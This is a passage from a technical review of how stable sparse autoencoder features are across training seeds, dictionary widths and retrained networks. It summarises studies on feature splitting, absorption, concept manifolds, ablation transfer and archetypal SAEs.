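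Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared region could produce such instability by making artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. When they trained TopK SAEs from several seeds, the features outside the plane recurred almost every time, but those in the plane recurred with a probability of about 0.25. The subspaces that the runs learned for the plane were still clearly more similar to each other than random subspaces would be.

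The low rate suggests that the runs differed by more than a rotation of their features within the plane. At the usual threshold of 0.7, a direction in the plane matches any other within about 46 degrees on either side, which covers a quarter of the circle. If another run had 20 features scattered around the plane, at least one would almost certainly match. Probably only a few of the learned features lay in the plane, or most pointed partly out of it.

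The true features were still recoverable from the data. Suppose that a data point $h$ contains one feature $g$ from the plane, and that the SAE reconstructs it as $\hat h$ using the correct features outside the plane and one unstable feature $\hat g$. Then

$$h-\hat h+\hat g\approx g$$

because the other features cancel. The researchers calculated this for many data points, grouped the results with k-means, and used the group centres to replace the unstable directions. This brought the directions much closer to the true ones. But when they fixed the new directions and retrained the encoder, the SAE did not explain more of the variance, so the training objective gave it no reason to prefer the true features. The procedure also needs to know how many true features lie in the plane, which nobody knows for a real language model.

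Gerasimov and colleagues use an artificial example to show that a shared region can cause instability. Their measurements on GPT-2 are consistent with this explanation, but they do not claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in a language model. Which features count as unstable depends on the thresholds they chose. The measurements cannot show whether the unstable features share one large region or many small ones, because many separate planes could together fill hundreds of dimensions.

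### Concepts on curved surfaces

Small shared regions could arise from concepts whose values vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for words such as days, colours and temperatures. The days of the week formed a ring, and other concepts formed curves or curved surfaces, with similar meanings close together. Gradually moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model seems to use the ring shape.

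An SAE can represent such a surface $\mathcal{M}$ compactly if a small, fixed group of features $S$ reconstructs every point on it:

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }x\in\mathcal{M}$$

Here $d_i$ is a decoder direction and $z_i(x)$ is its activation. The group should have no more features than the surface needs dimensions. The SAE can instead tile the surface with features that each cover one patch.

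Different runs can tile the same ring of data differently. Suppose one run learns three features that point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either run can reconstruct every point on the ring exactly with at most two active features. If the data are evenly spread around the ring, the average total activation is also the same, so a penalty on total activation would not favour either tiling. But each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as recurring at a threshold of 0.7.

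With seven evenly spaced features per run, a feature can be at most about 26 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other run, a cosine of 0.90. All the features would count as recurring, even if one run had a feature centred on each day and the other had features centred between days. Cosine matching can therefore miss a difference in tiling, although different tilings can also make features look unstable.

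Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of compact representation and tiling in Llama. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Most of these SAEs represented years with some features that tracked the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that indicated the decade. For days of the week, different features covered different parts of the ring. Reconstructing a surface well took many more features than the surface had dimensions, and these features partly duplicated one another.

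They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs represented the shapes most compactly when about four features could be active at once. When fewer could be active, unrelated groups of features shared a shape, and when more could be active, many redundant features were active at each point.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different starting weights can lead to different but equally valid tilings, which would explain some of the instability between runs. They infer this from how individual SAEs divide surfaces rather than from comparing seeds. The explanation also does not obviously fit the unstable features in GPT-2, because word fragments such as "Tro", unlike years or temperatures, have no natural order.

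Researchers could test the idea by checking whether two runs have groups of features that cover the same surface. Comparing directions is a poor way to find these groups, because features at opposite ends of a surface may point in very different directions. For three known concepts in Llama, Bhalla and colleagues could identify the groups from how often the features were active together, but not from the cosine similarities between their decoder directions.

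### Removing a feature and its match

Even features that match may not do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, took 128 features from each SAE, and found their one-to-one matches in the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

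For each pair, Li removed the feature from one layer of the image model and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's final output. Li then restored the feature, removed its match instead, and recorded the change $\delta'$. The error is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

where the sums run over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. For instance, a match whose removal has the same kind of effect but only half the size just passes.

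| Setting | Decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7 | Passed the removal test | Passed, among pairs with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 20% | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 52% | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 79% | 70% | 89% |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, so most of the variation between settings came from the number of close matches. But in layer 6 of DINOv2, two in five of the pairs that met this strict matching rule had different effects.

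Li used several controls to rule out passes by chance. When the second SAE had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. When Li shuffled the matches among trained features, none of 4,608 pairs passed. In two settings, Li also trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed.

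Two features with the same direction can still be active on different parts of an image or with different strengths. Li combines these differences in a second error, calculated at the layer where the removal takes place:

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the features' activations across all image patches, and $r$ is the overall strength of the second feature relative to the first. If two features have the same direction and strength ($c=r=1$) but $\rho$ is only 0.7, the error is $2-1.4=0.6$, which is above 0.25. For any $r$, the error is at least $1-(c\rho)^2$, so it can be 0.25 or lower only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would therefore fail this check even if both features were active on the same patches.

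Li copied each SAE and shuffled the encoder units among the features while leaving the decoder directions unchanged. Every feature then had a match with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

The layer error correctly predicted the result of the removal test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It takes much less computation because it does not require running the rest of the image model. But it cannot entirely replace the full test. One pair had a layer error of only 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, so the later layers had amplified a small difference.

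Li also checked whether several features of the second SAE could together replace a feature that had no good match. In each setting, a fitted weighted sum of all the second SAE's features passed for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 poorly matched pairs. This is consistent with the idea that runs divide the same region differently, as the ring shows. At a point 60 degrees around the ring, the first run's feature at 0 degrees is active, while the only active feature in the second run is the one at 60 degrees. No weighted sum can turn a contribution along 60 degrees into one along 0 degrees. The two runs may therefore cover the same ring even though the second has no replacement for any single feature of the first.

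Li could not determine whether features that pass also keep their meaning, because more than 90% of the sampled features matched no single category in the available object labels. The experiment used image models and SAEs with a penalty on total activation, so the percentages may differ for TopK SAEs on language models.

### Plausible explanations from random networks

SAEs can get high explanation scores even on networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE, then use each description to judge whether marked words in a text activated that feature.

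Explanation scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially the larger ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so the word no longer had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to the level of guessing. To score well, a network therefore has to treat the same word consistently, but it does not have to learn anything.

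Random weights can preserve sparse structure that is already in the text. If the input is $x=Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse activations $z$ are the same, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result this explains.

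Most features in random networks responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average explanation score is insufficient evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs fail on trained models.

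Recurrence separates the two cases much better. In the random-weight GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues used as a control, SAE features could also get high explanation scores, but few of them recurred across seeds. This may again be partly because the SAEs had too few features, only 16,384 for GPT-2's roughly 50,000 different tokens. If the main structure in a random network is the identity of each token, features from different runs may represent different tokens or combinations of tokens, so a feature could describe its tokens correctly and still not recur.

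Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. They compared normal SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with three restricted versions. One had random decoder directions that never changed. Another had to keep every decoder direction within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start. The third had random encoder directions that never changed, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. For BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features, the results were:

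| | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Fixed random decoder | Fixed random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy in classifying text with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Score for editing facts in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The SAE with its decoder near the random start had an explanation score of about 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. But when the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 (guessing would score 0.5). This makes sense because an explanation describes when a feature is active, which depends mainly on the encoder. A good score suggests that the encoder has found a recognisable pattern in the text, but it is only weak evidence that the decoder direction is right.

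The restricted versions were not entirely random, which weakens the comparison as evidence against SAEs. A cosine of 0.8 still allows 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training, and the encoder was free to learn. Also, no single restricted version matched the trained SAE on every measure.

The result nevertheless shows that explanation scores are weak evidence of recurrence. Suppose researchers trained two SAEs whose decoders had to stay near different random starts. Even if a feature in each SAE moved as far as this constraint allowed towards the same new direction, the cosine between the two features would typically be only about 0.4. Almost no features would recur at a threshold of 0.7, but both SAEs could still have explanation scores close to 0.9.

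Repeating the explanation test would not reveal the problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times and got a mean of 0.84 with a standard deviation of only 0.004, but the score could not reliably distinguish between similar SAEs trained with different settings. Chanin also could not check the score against known true features, because the artificial data that provide them contain no language to explain.

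## Changing the size of the dictionary or the network

In most comparisons so far, both runs had the same number of components. When the numbers differ, some components have to change even if the method works perfectly. Researchers then need to separate the changes caused by the new number from those a new random seed would have caused anyway.

### One more cluster or topic

In k-means, every point belongs to exactly one cluster, so an additional cluster has to take its members from existing ones. If the data contain separate groups, the new centre usually splits one group and leaves the others alone. Without such groups, it can change every cluster. For points spread evenly along a line, k-means returns the two halves with $K=2$ and the three thirds with $K=3$. The middle third contains one third of each half, so it does not fit inside either of the old clusters. With $K=4$, each half splits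 in two.

Topics behave similarly, because the topic proportions in a document always add up to 100%. Suppose a model has an "election" topic and an "economy" topic that covers both jobs and taxes. Adding a third topic may split "economy" into jobs and taxes. The new topic may also take words about government budgets from both old topics, changing both of their word lists.

A single run at each size cannot show which changes are due to size, because runs of the same size also differ. Pairs of LDA runs with 50 topics on the *USA Today* articles differed in eight topics on average, so if eight topics disappeared in a run with 51, the extra topic might not be the reason. A fair test compares the agreement between sizes with the agreement between seeds at the same size.

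To choose the number of topics, researchers can fit the model repeatedly for each candidate number, match the topics across runs, and pick the number with the highest average agreement. The number they pick can depend on the agreement score they use, as it did when Magsarjav and colleagues ran LDA on 20 Newsgroups. As with clusters, high agreement does not show that the number is right, because runs with too few topics may all merge the same two similar themes.

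Several SAE features can be active on the same input, so a new feature does not have to take inputs away from an old one, as a new cluster does. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared k-means clustering and SAEs on embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text. As they increased the number of clusters, the clusters became strictly smaller. Wider SAEs had about as many broad features as narrower SAEs, plus a long tail of specific features.

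### Splitting and absorption

When the dictionary grows, several more specific features can replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example from Bricken and colleagues (2023). One SAE had a feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE instead had three features, which responded to letters, digits and encoded ASCII text within base64.

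The three new features may reflect distinctions that the language model makes, but splitting can also happen when there are no more features to find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two true features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 features had a lower total loss than the best dictionary with two. This was true for every sparsity penalty weight they tried up to about 7.

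In feature absorption, the broad feature survives but is inactive on some inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues found an example in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, which Shi and colleagues also describe. One feature responded to words that begin with S but was inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. Removing the "short" feature lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the average for the other letters, by more than 6. Removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. The "short" feature therefore carried the information that the word begins with S.

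The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "begins with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length 1, and the activation vector for "short" is $w_1+w_2$. An SAE with one feature for each direction activates both at 1 on "short", for a total of 2. Suppose instead that the second feature points along $w_1+w_2$, and the first feature's encoder responds to $w_1-w_2$, so that it gives zero on "short". The reconstruction is still exact on every word, but the total activation on "short" falls to 1, or to 1.41 if the SAE keeps its decoder directions at length 1.

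Across the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested, the average absorption rate rose with width and reached about 0.35. The exact rates depend on three thresholds the researchers set by hand, and the tests covered only first letters. A "begins with S" feature may recur at every width but with different exceptions, which makes runs harder to compare.

Dictionaries that are too narrow merge features that often occur together. In an SAE with 4,096 features, Peng and colleagues found one that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. An SAE with 131,072 features had separate features for these.

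### Blue squares

Splitting and absorption involve a general concept and a more specific one, but a sparsity penalty can also favour features that combine unrelated concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six basic features are enough to describe every object, and each object needs two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A wider SAE can instead learn all nine combinations, so that each object needs only one feature.

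If the basic directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a blue square has a total activation of 2 with the basic features and 1.41 with the combined one. Both dictionaries reconstruct it exactly, so a penalty on total activation favours the nine combinations. A TopK SAE with $k=1$ would have to use them. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 basic features but 100 combined ones. A narrow SAE doesn't have room for the combinations, so widening the dictionary can replace basic features with combined ones.

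The example assumes that every blue square has the same activation vector. If the colour and the shape can vary in strength independently, the vectors for blue squares fill part of a plane, and a single direction covers only a line in it. For a blue square with strengths of 1 and 0.5, the combined feature leaves 10% of the vector's squared length unexplained. Peng and colleagues prove more generally that if the true features vary independently enough in all their combinations, no other dictionary can describe the data exactly with fewer active features per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features per input to describe the data exactly. Whether wide SAEs learn combinations therefore depends partly on how freely the concepts vary in the network.

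### Stitching SAEs of different widths

Leask and colleagues trained eight ReLU SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 8 to find out what a wider SAE adds. The narrowest had 768 features, and the width doubled each time up to 98,304. All were trained on 300 million tokens with the same sparsity penalty. As width increased, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the number of active features per token stayed between about 35 and 44.

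An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its features, so researchers can insert a feature from a wider SAE into a narrower one by adding its contribution. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. Adding a feature that the narrower SAE lacks should reduce the error. If the narrower SAE already has a similar feature, adding another duplicates information. For example, if the correct contribution is 1 and each SAE supplies 0.9, the total becomes 1.8 and the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.64.

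For GPT-2, the similarity of the decoder directions largely predicted which of the two would happen. Features of the wider SAE with a cosine below 0.7 to every feature of the narrower one tended to reduce the error, and the others tended to increase it. Leask and colleagues call the former novel features and the latter reconstruction features. They then turned one SAE into the next wider one in two steps:

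1. Add the novel features one at a time. This raises the number of active features per token.
2. Link each reconstruction feature to every feature of the narrower SAE with a cosine above 0.7, and swap each linked group as a whole. This usually lowers the number of active features, because the wider SAE represents the same information more sparsely.

On average, both steps reduced the error, and the researchers repeated them from 768 features up to 12,288.

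In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 were novel compared with the SAE half its size. Adding them to the narrower SAE cut its error by almost 10%, which closed about half of the gap in error between the two. One novel feature responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the narrower SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the narrower SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the wider SAE's was 0.29 higher. This implies that the narrower SAE had missed something, not just represented it more coarsely.

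Differences between seeds cannot explain most of these novel features. When Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of the same size (3,072 features), 94% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.7. When they compared an SAE of 768 features with one of 1,536, only 57% of the wider SAE's features had such a counterpart. The 94% figure comes from small ReLU SAEs and a lenient matching rule, so it does not contradict the much lower overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in wider TopK SAEs.

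### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some reconstruction features resembled several features of the narrower SAE at once, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square". To test whether wide SAEs contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

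The direction for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check whether other decompositions also made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features, which suggests that features of a wide SAE are often built from those of a narrower one.

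Leask and colleagues conclude that narrow SAEs miss some features and that the features of wide SAEs can often be divided further. If so, no single width would give a unique and complete list of basic features. They recommend choosing the width to suit the task.

The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, far more than the roughly 8% that four of 2,304 random directions would explain, but almost half remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-SAE reconstructs only the decoder weights and does not test activations or the effects of interventions. The direction for Einstein may lie near the one for scientists because the concepts are related, even if the network uses "Einstein" as a unit of its own.

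### Features that persist or return

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs of different widths share more than these results suggest. Their theory assumes that a network has a fixed list of $M$ true features, which they call atoms. It predicts that an SAE with fewer than $M$ features will find the most common atoms, and that a wider one will keep these and add rarer ones. More precisely, if $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and the atoms are numbered from the most to the least common, an SAE of width $m$ with a low enough loss finds every atom for which

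$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M}p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms for which the dictionary has no room. The theorem also requires the right number of active features, and each atom must sometimes be active without any given other one.

The guarantee is weak. If $p_i$ falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be found grows only with the square root of the width, so doubling the width raises that number by about 41%. In simulations, SAEs found many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

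Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia, using TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. At the usual threshold of 0.7, 73% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAE for Google's model had a counterpart in all five wider SAEs, as did 69% of those for Nvidia's. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 60% and 66%. Common features persisted more often than rare ones.

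These results are compatible with those from stitching. Peng and colleagues check which features of a narrow SAE survive in wider ones, whereas novel features are those that a wider SAE has and the narrow one lacks. A narrow SAE can be incomplete even if most of its features survive at greater widths. Persistence also does not show that a feature is indivisible, since a common combination such as "blue square" could persist.

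The theory predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting will return once the dictionary is wide enough for both the broad feature and the specific ones. The table shows how often the feature for the prefix "a" was active on four longer prefixes:

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

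At a width of 2,048, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the broad "a" feature on most of these inputs. At 131,072, the SAE had features for the longer prefixes and a nearly complete one for "a". An analyst who compared only the two smaller SAEs would have concluded that the broad feature had disappeared.

The widest SAEs also had more active features per input, 128 compared with 32 for the narrow ones. When Peng and colleagues allowed the narrower SAEs 128 active features too, the broad feature no longer disappeared. It may therefore have disappeared mainly because the limit on active features was too strict. Studies that change the width and this limit together cannot show which one caused the result.

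Theories about the best possible dictionary are also of little help in predicting what an SAE learns when its training ends at a different one. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 SAEs trained on artificial data in which some features occurred only together with others. None recovered the full dictionary or merged features as theory predicted, although their reconstructions were almost perfect.

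### The limit of a very wide dictionary

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses dictionaries that can grow without limit. With a penalty on total activation, one of the best solutions gives every data point its own feature. If a data point needs two features with different directions, a single feature in the direction of that data point reconstructs it equally well with less total activation. With a large enough dictionary, the SAE can make this replacement for every data point.

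One feature can represent all the points on the same ray, a half-line that starts at the SAE's bias vector, so fewer features are enough when several points share a ray. Points very close to the bias need no feature, and a stronger penalty extends this to points farther away. In a test on points arranged in a cross, a dictionary with room for 30 features used only four, one for each arm. Activations from a language model probably lie on far more rays than any dictionary could cover, so wider SAEs can keep splitting their features.

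Dorrell also proves that the best dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, the SAE can lower its loss by splitting "dog" into breeds or by making "dog" inactive on labradors. In an SAE for GPT-2, all of about 14 million pairs of features satisfied a condition that rules out such hierarchies.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding that broad and specific features can coexist in very wide SAEs. Dorrell assumes a penalty on total activation, while Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs, which do not penalize a second active feature as long as the number of active features stays within the limit. The theorem also covers only dictionaries with fewer features than the network has atoms, so it does not apply to a dictionary with room for every data point.

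Curved structure could use up the additional width long before that point. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the training of an SAE as a budgeting problem. The SAE has $N$ features to distribute among the concepts in the data, and it minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of concept $i$, $n_i$ is the number of features it receives, and $L_i$ is the remaining loss on it. A concept that is simply present or absent needs one feature, and more do not help. A ring or a curved surface is different because the SAE can tile it ever more finely. When the researchers trained ReLU SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling until the SAEs had dozens of features.

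Suppose the frequency of the $i$th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a concept with $n_i$ features falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that receive at least one feature grows in proportion to the width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, increasing the width tenfold gives only 6.3 times as many concepts. A single curved concept can have a large effect if it is very common. In one simulation, such a concept took up most of an SAE's 100 million features, and the SAE found only 3 million concepts.

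Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real network. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile the surface, and the loss stopped falling early. Bhalla and colleagues found curved concepts in Llama that SAEs covered with many overlapping features, which suggests that the problem is at least plausible.

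Under some conditions, growth does stop. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained SAEs on small networks with 64 hidden neurons that solved three simple logical tasks. They varied the SAEs' width from 0.5 to 16 times the number of neurons and measured the effective number of features. This measure has the same formula as the effective rank, but uses each feature's share of the total activation instead of the singular values. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one of them has 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, they count as only 1.2.

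With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the effective number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, it kept rising at every width tested, and with a weight of 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. This fits Dorrell's result that a stronger penalty reduces the number of features the best solution needs. But the tasks had a small, known structure, unlike language. The features could also change from one width to the next even if their number stayed constant.

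### Units that recur in retrained networks

The network has stayed the same so far, but training it again can also change its internal representations. Researchers can measure this without an SAE by comparing individual neurons, which are part of the network, so no second method is required to find them.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks from different random starts, and all reached about 58.7% accuracy. They matched units in the same layer of different networks by the correlation between their activations on the same images. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some units had no close counterpart. Matches were closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth.

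Some units without a counterpart may be parts of something that both networks represent. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five. They found that groups of units in different networks covered similar subspaces with different individual directions, much as the unstable SAE features of GPT-2 did.

In language models, few individual neurons recur. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed in their random seed, using 100 million tokens. For neuron $i$ of one model, they computed

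$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j\rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

where $M$ is the set of the other four models and $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$. The baseline $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the same correlation after a random, approximate rotation of the neurons in each layer. Subtracting it removes the agreement that would remain if individual neurons had no special role.

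Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5. Only 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) met this threshold, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most of the universal neurons had clear meanings. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical texts. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through the training of five models. More than 80% were still universal at later stages, and removing them made the models' predictions clearly worse.

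Retrained networks may still represent the same concepts despite the low percentages, because they could represent a concept along directions that do not coincide with any neuron. SAEs are meant to find such directions, but using them brings back the variation between SAE runs.

### Separating the network from the SAE

Researchers match features from different networks by comparing their activations on the same texts. Each network has its own activation space, so the cosine between decoder directions cannot be used. Peng and colleagues compared activations for their two embedding models, using an SAE with 131,072 features for each. About 11,000 features (8%) had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had a match with a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches included features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code.

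It is unclear why the other 92% have no match. Some may reflect concepts that only one model represents, but others may be missing because two SAEs of this width would disagree even on the same model. To tell these apart, researchers could train several networks from different seeds and several SAEs on each, and apply the same matching rule throughout. Suppose 70% of features recur between two SAEs on the same network, but only 50% between SAEs on different networks. Differences between SAEs then account for a loss of 30 percentage points, and retraining the network accounts for another 20. An even more informative test would be to search the second network only for features that recur in nearly every SAE on the first.

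Another approach is to use one SAE for all the networks. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of several language models into a common space and trains a single TopK SAE there, with 32,768 features and $k=32$. When two models processed the same input, the Jaccard index of their active features was between 0.59 and 0.61, so they shared about 24 of 32. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. Because there was only one SAE, differences between SAE runs cannot have caused the remaining disagreement, but the translation could have. The translation could also have raised the overlap by making the models' activations more alike.

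## Training methods that make runs agree

Researchers have tried to make SAE runs agree by giving every run the same starting point, restricting the solutions that training can reach, computing the activations more exactly, or combining the features of several runs. A shared starting point can produce agreement even if the data contribute nothing to it, so when researchers report stable features, it is important to know which approach made them stable.

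### Archetypal SAEs and their shared start

The decoder directions of an ordinary SAE can point anywhere. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Each direction therefore lies in the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains every point. For three points in a plane, the hull is the triangle with those points as its corners.

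Hundreds of millions of activations are too many to weight individually, so Fel and colleagues first reduced them to 32,000 k-means centres. The dictionary is then

$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

where the rows of $C$ are the centres, each row of $W$ holds the weights for one feature, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction that lets directions leave the hull slightly. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but not $C$.

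On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 features, the average cosine between directions matched across runs was 0.927 for the archetypal SAE and 0.542 for a TopK SAE. Both explained about 89% of the variance. Two variants of matrix factorisation were as stable as the archetypal SAE but explained only 55% and 67% of the variance. The archetypal SAE seemed to combine the stability of matrix factorisation with the accuracy of the TopK SAE, which Fel and colleagues attributed to the convex hull.

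Their published code suggests another explanation. At the start of training, each row of $W$ has all its weight on a single centre, and $\Lambda$ is zero. Every run that uses the same centres therefore starts with the same dictionary. The encoder weights and the order of the data still differ, but the stability score is computed only from the decoder.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, tested whether the hull or the start was responsible. They used Fel and colleagues' public example, which analyses DINOv2's activations on pictures of rabbits, and repeated the test on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The table converts their distances into average cosines:

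| SAE | Starting directions | DINOv2: cosine | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia: cosine | Pythia: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random, different in each run | 0.567 | 57% | 0.800 | 94% |
| Archetypal | Shared k-means centres | 0.757 | 54% | 0.830 | 76% |
| Archetypal, hull constraint removed | Shared k-means centres | 0.932 | 57% | 0.888 | 91% |
| TopK | Shared k-means centres | 0.932 | 57% | 0.888 | 91% |

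The last two rows match exactly because they describe the same model, so they count as one result. As Brzozowski and Chung point out, an archetypal SAE without the constraint and the limit on $\Lambda$ is a TopK SAE that starts from k-means centres. The result is damaging to the original explanation, because an ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal SAE with the same start. Both pairs of runs began with a cosine of 1, so training moved the archetypal runs further apart than the ordinary ones.

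### Agreeing at the end and converging

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs with different starts move towards a common solution. Only stabilisation shows that the data made the runs converge. To measure it, researchers have to track agreement throughout training.

The experiment trained SAEs on Pythia-160M for 50 million tokens and compared runs using nearest-neighbour matching. For archetypal SAEs that started from random weights and corrections, the average cosine similarity between runs rose from about 0.12 to 0.65. For TopK SAEs with random starts, it reached 0.83. Archetypal SAEs with a shared start stayed similar throughout, so their agreement was not evidence of convergence. In this experiment, the hull constraint allowed runs to converge but slowed their convergence.

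The experiments covered one class of images and one layer of one language model, with a single set of centres and no search for better settings. A useful further test would be to have each run compute its own centres from a different sample, which would keep the advantages of a k-means start without giving the runs identical dictionaries. There is no general reason to expect a convex hull to guarantee agreement. *Archetypal Analysis++* describes how the results of archetypal analysis, the statistical method that archetypal SAEs are named after, depend on the starting values because of local minima.

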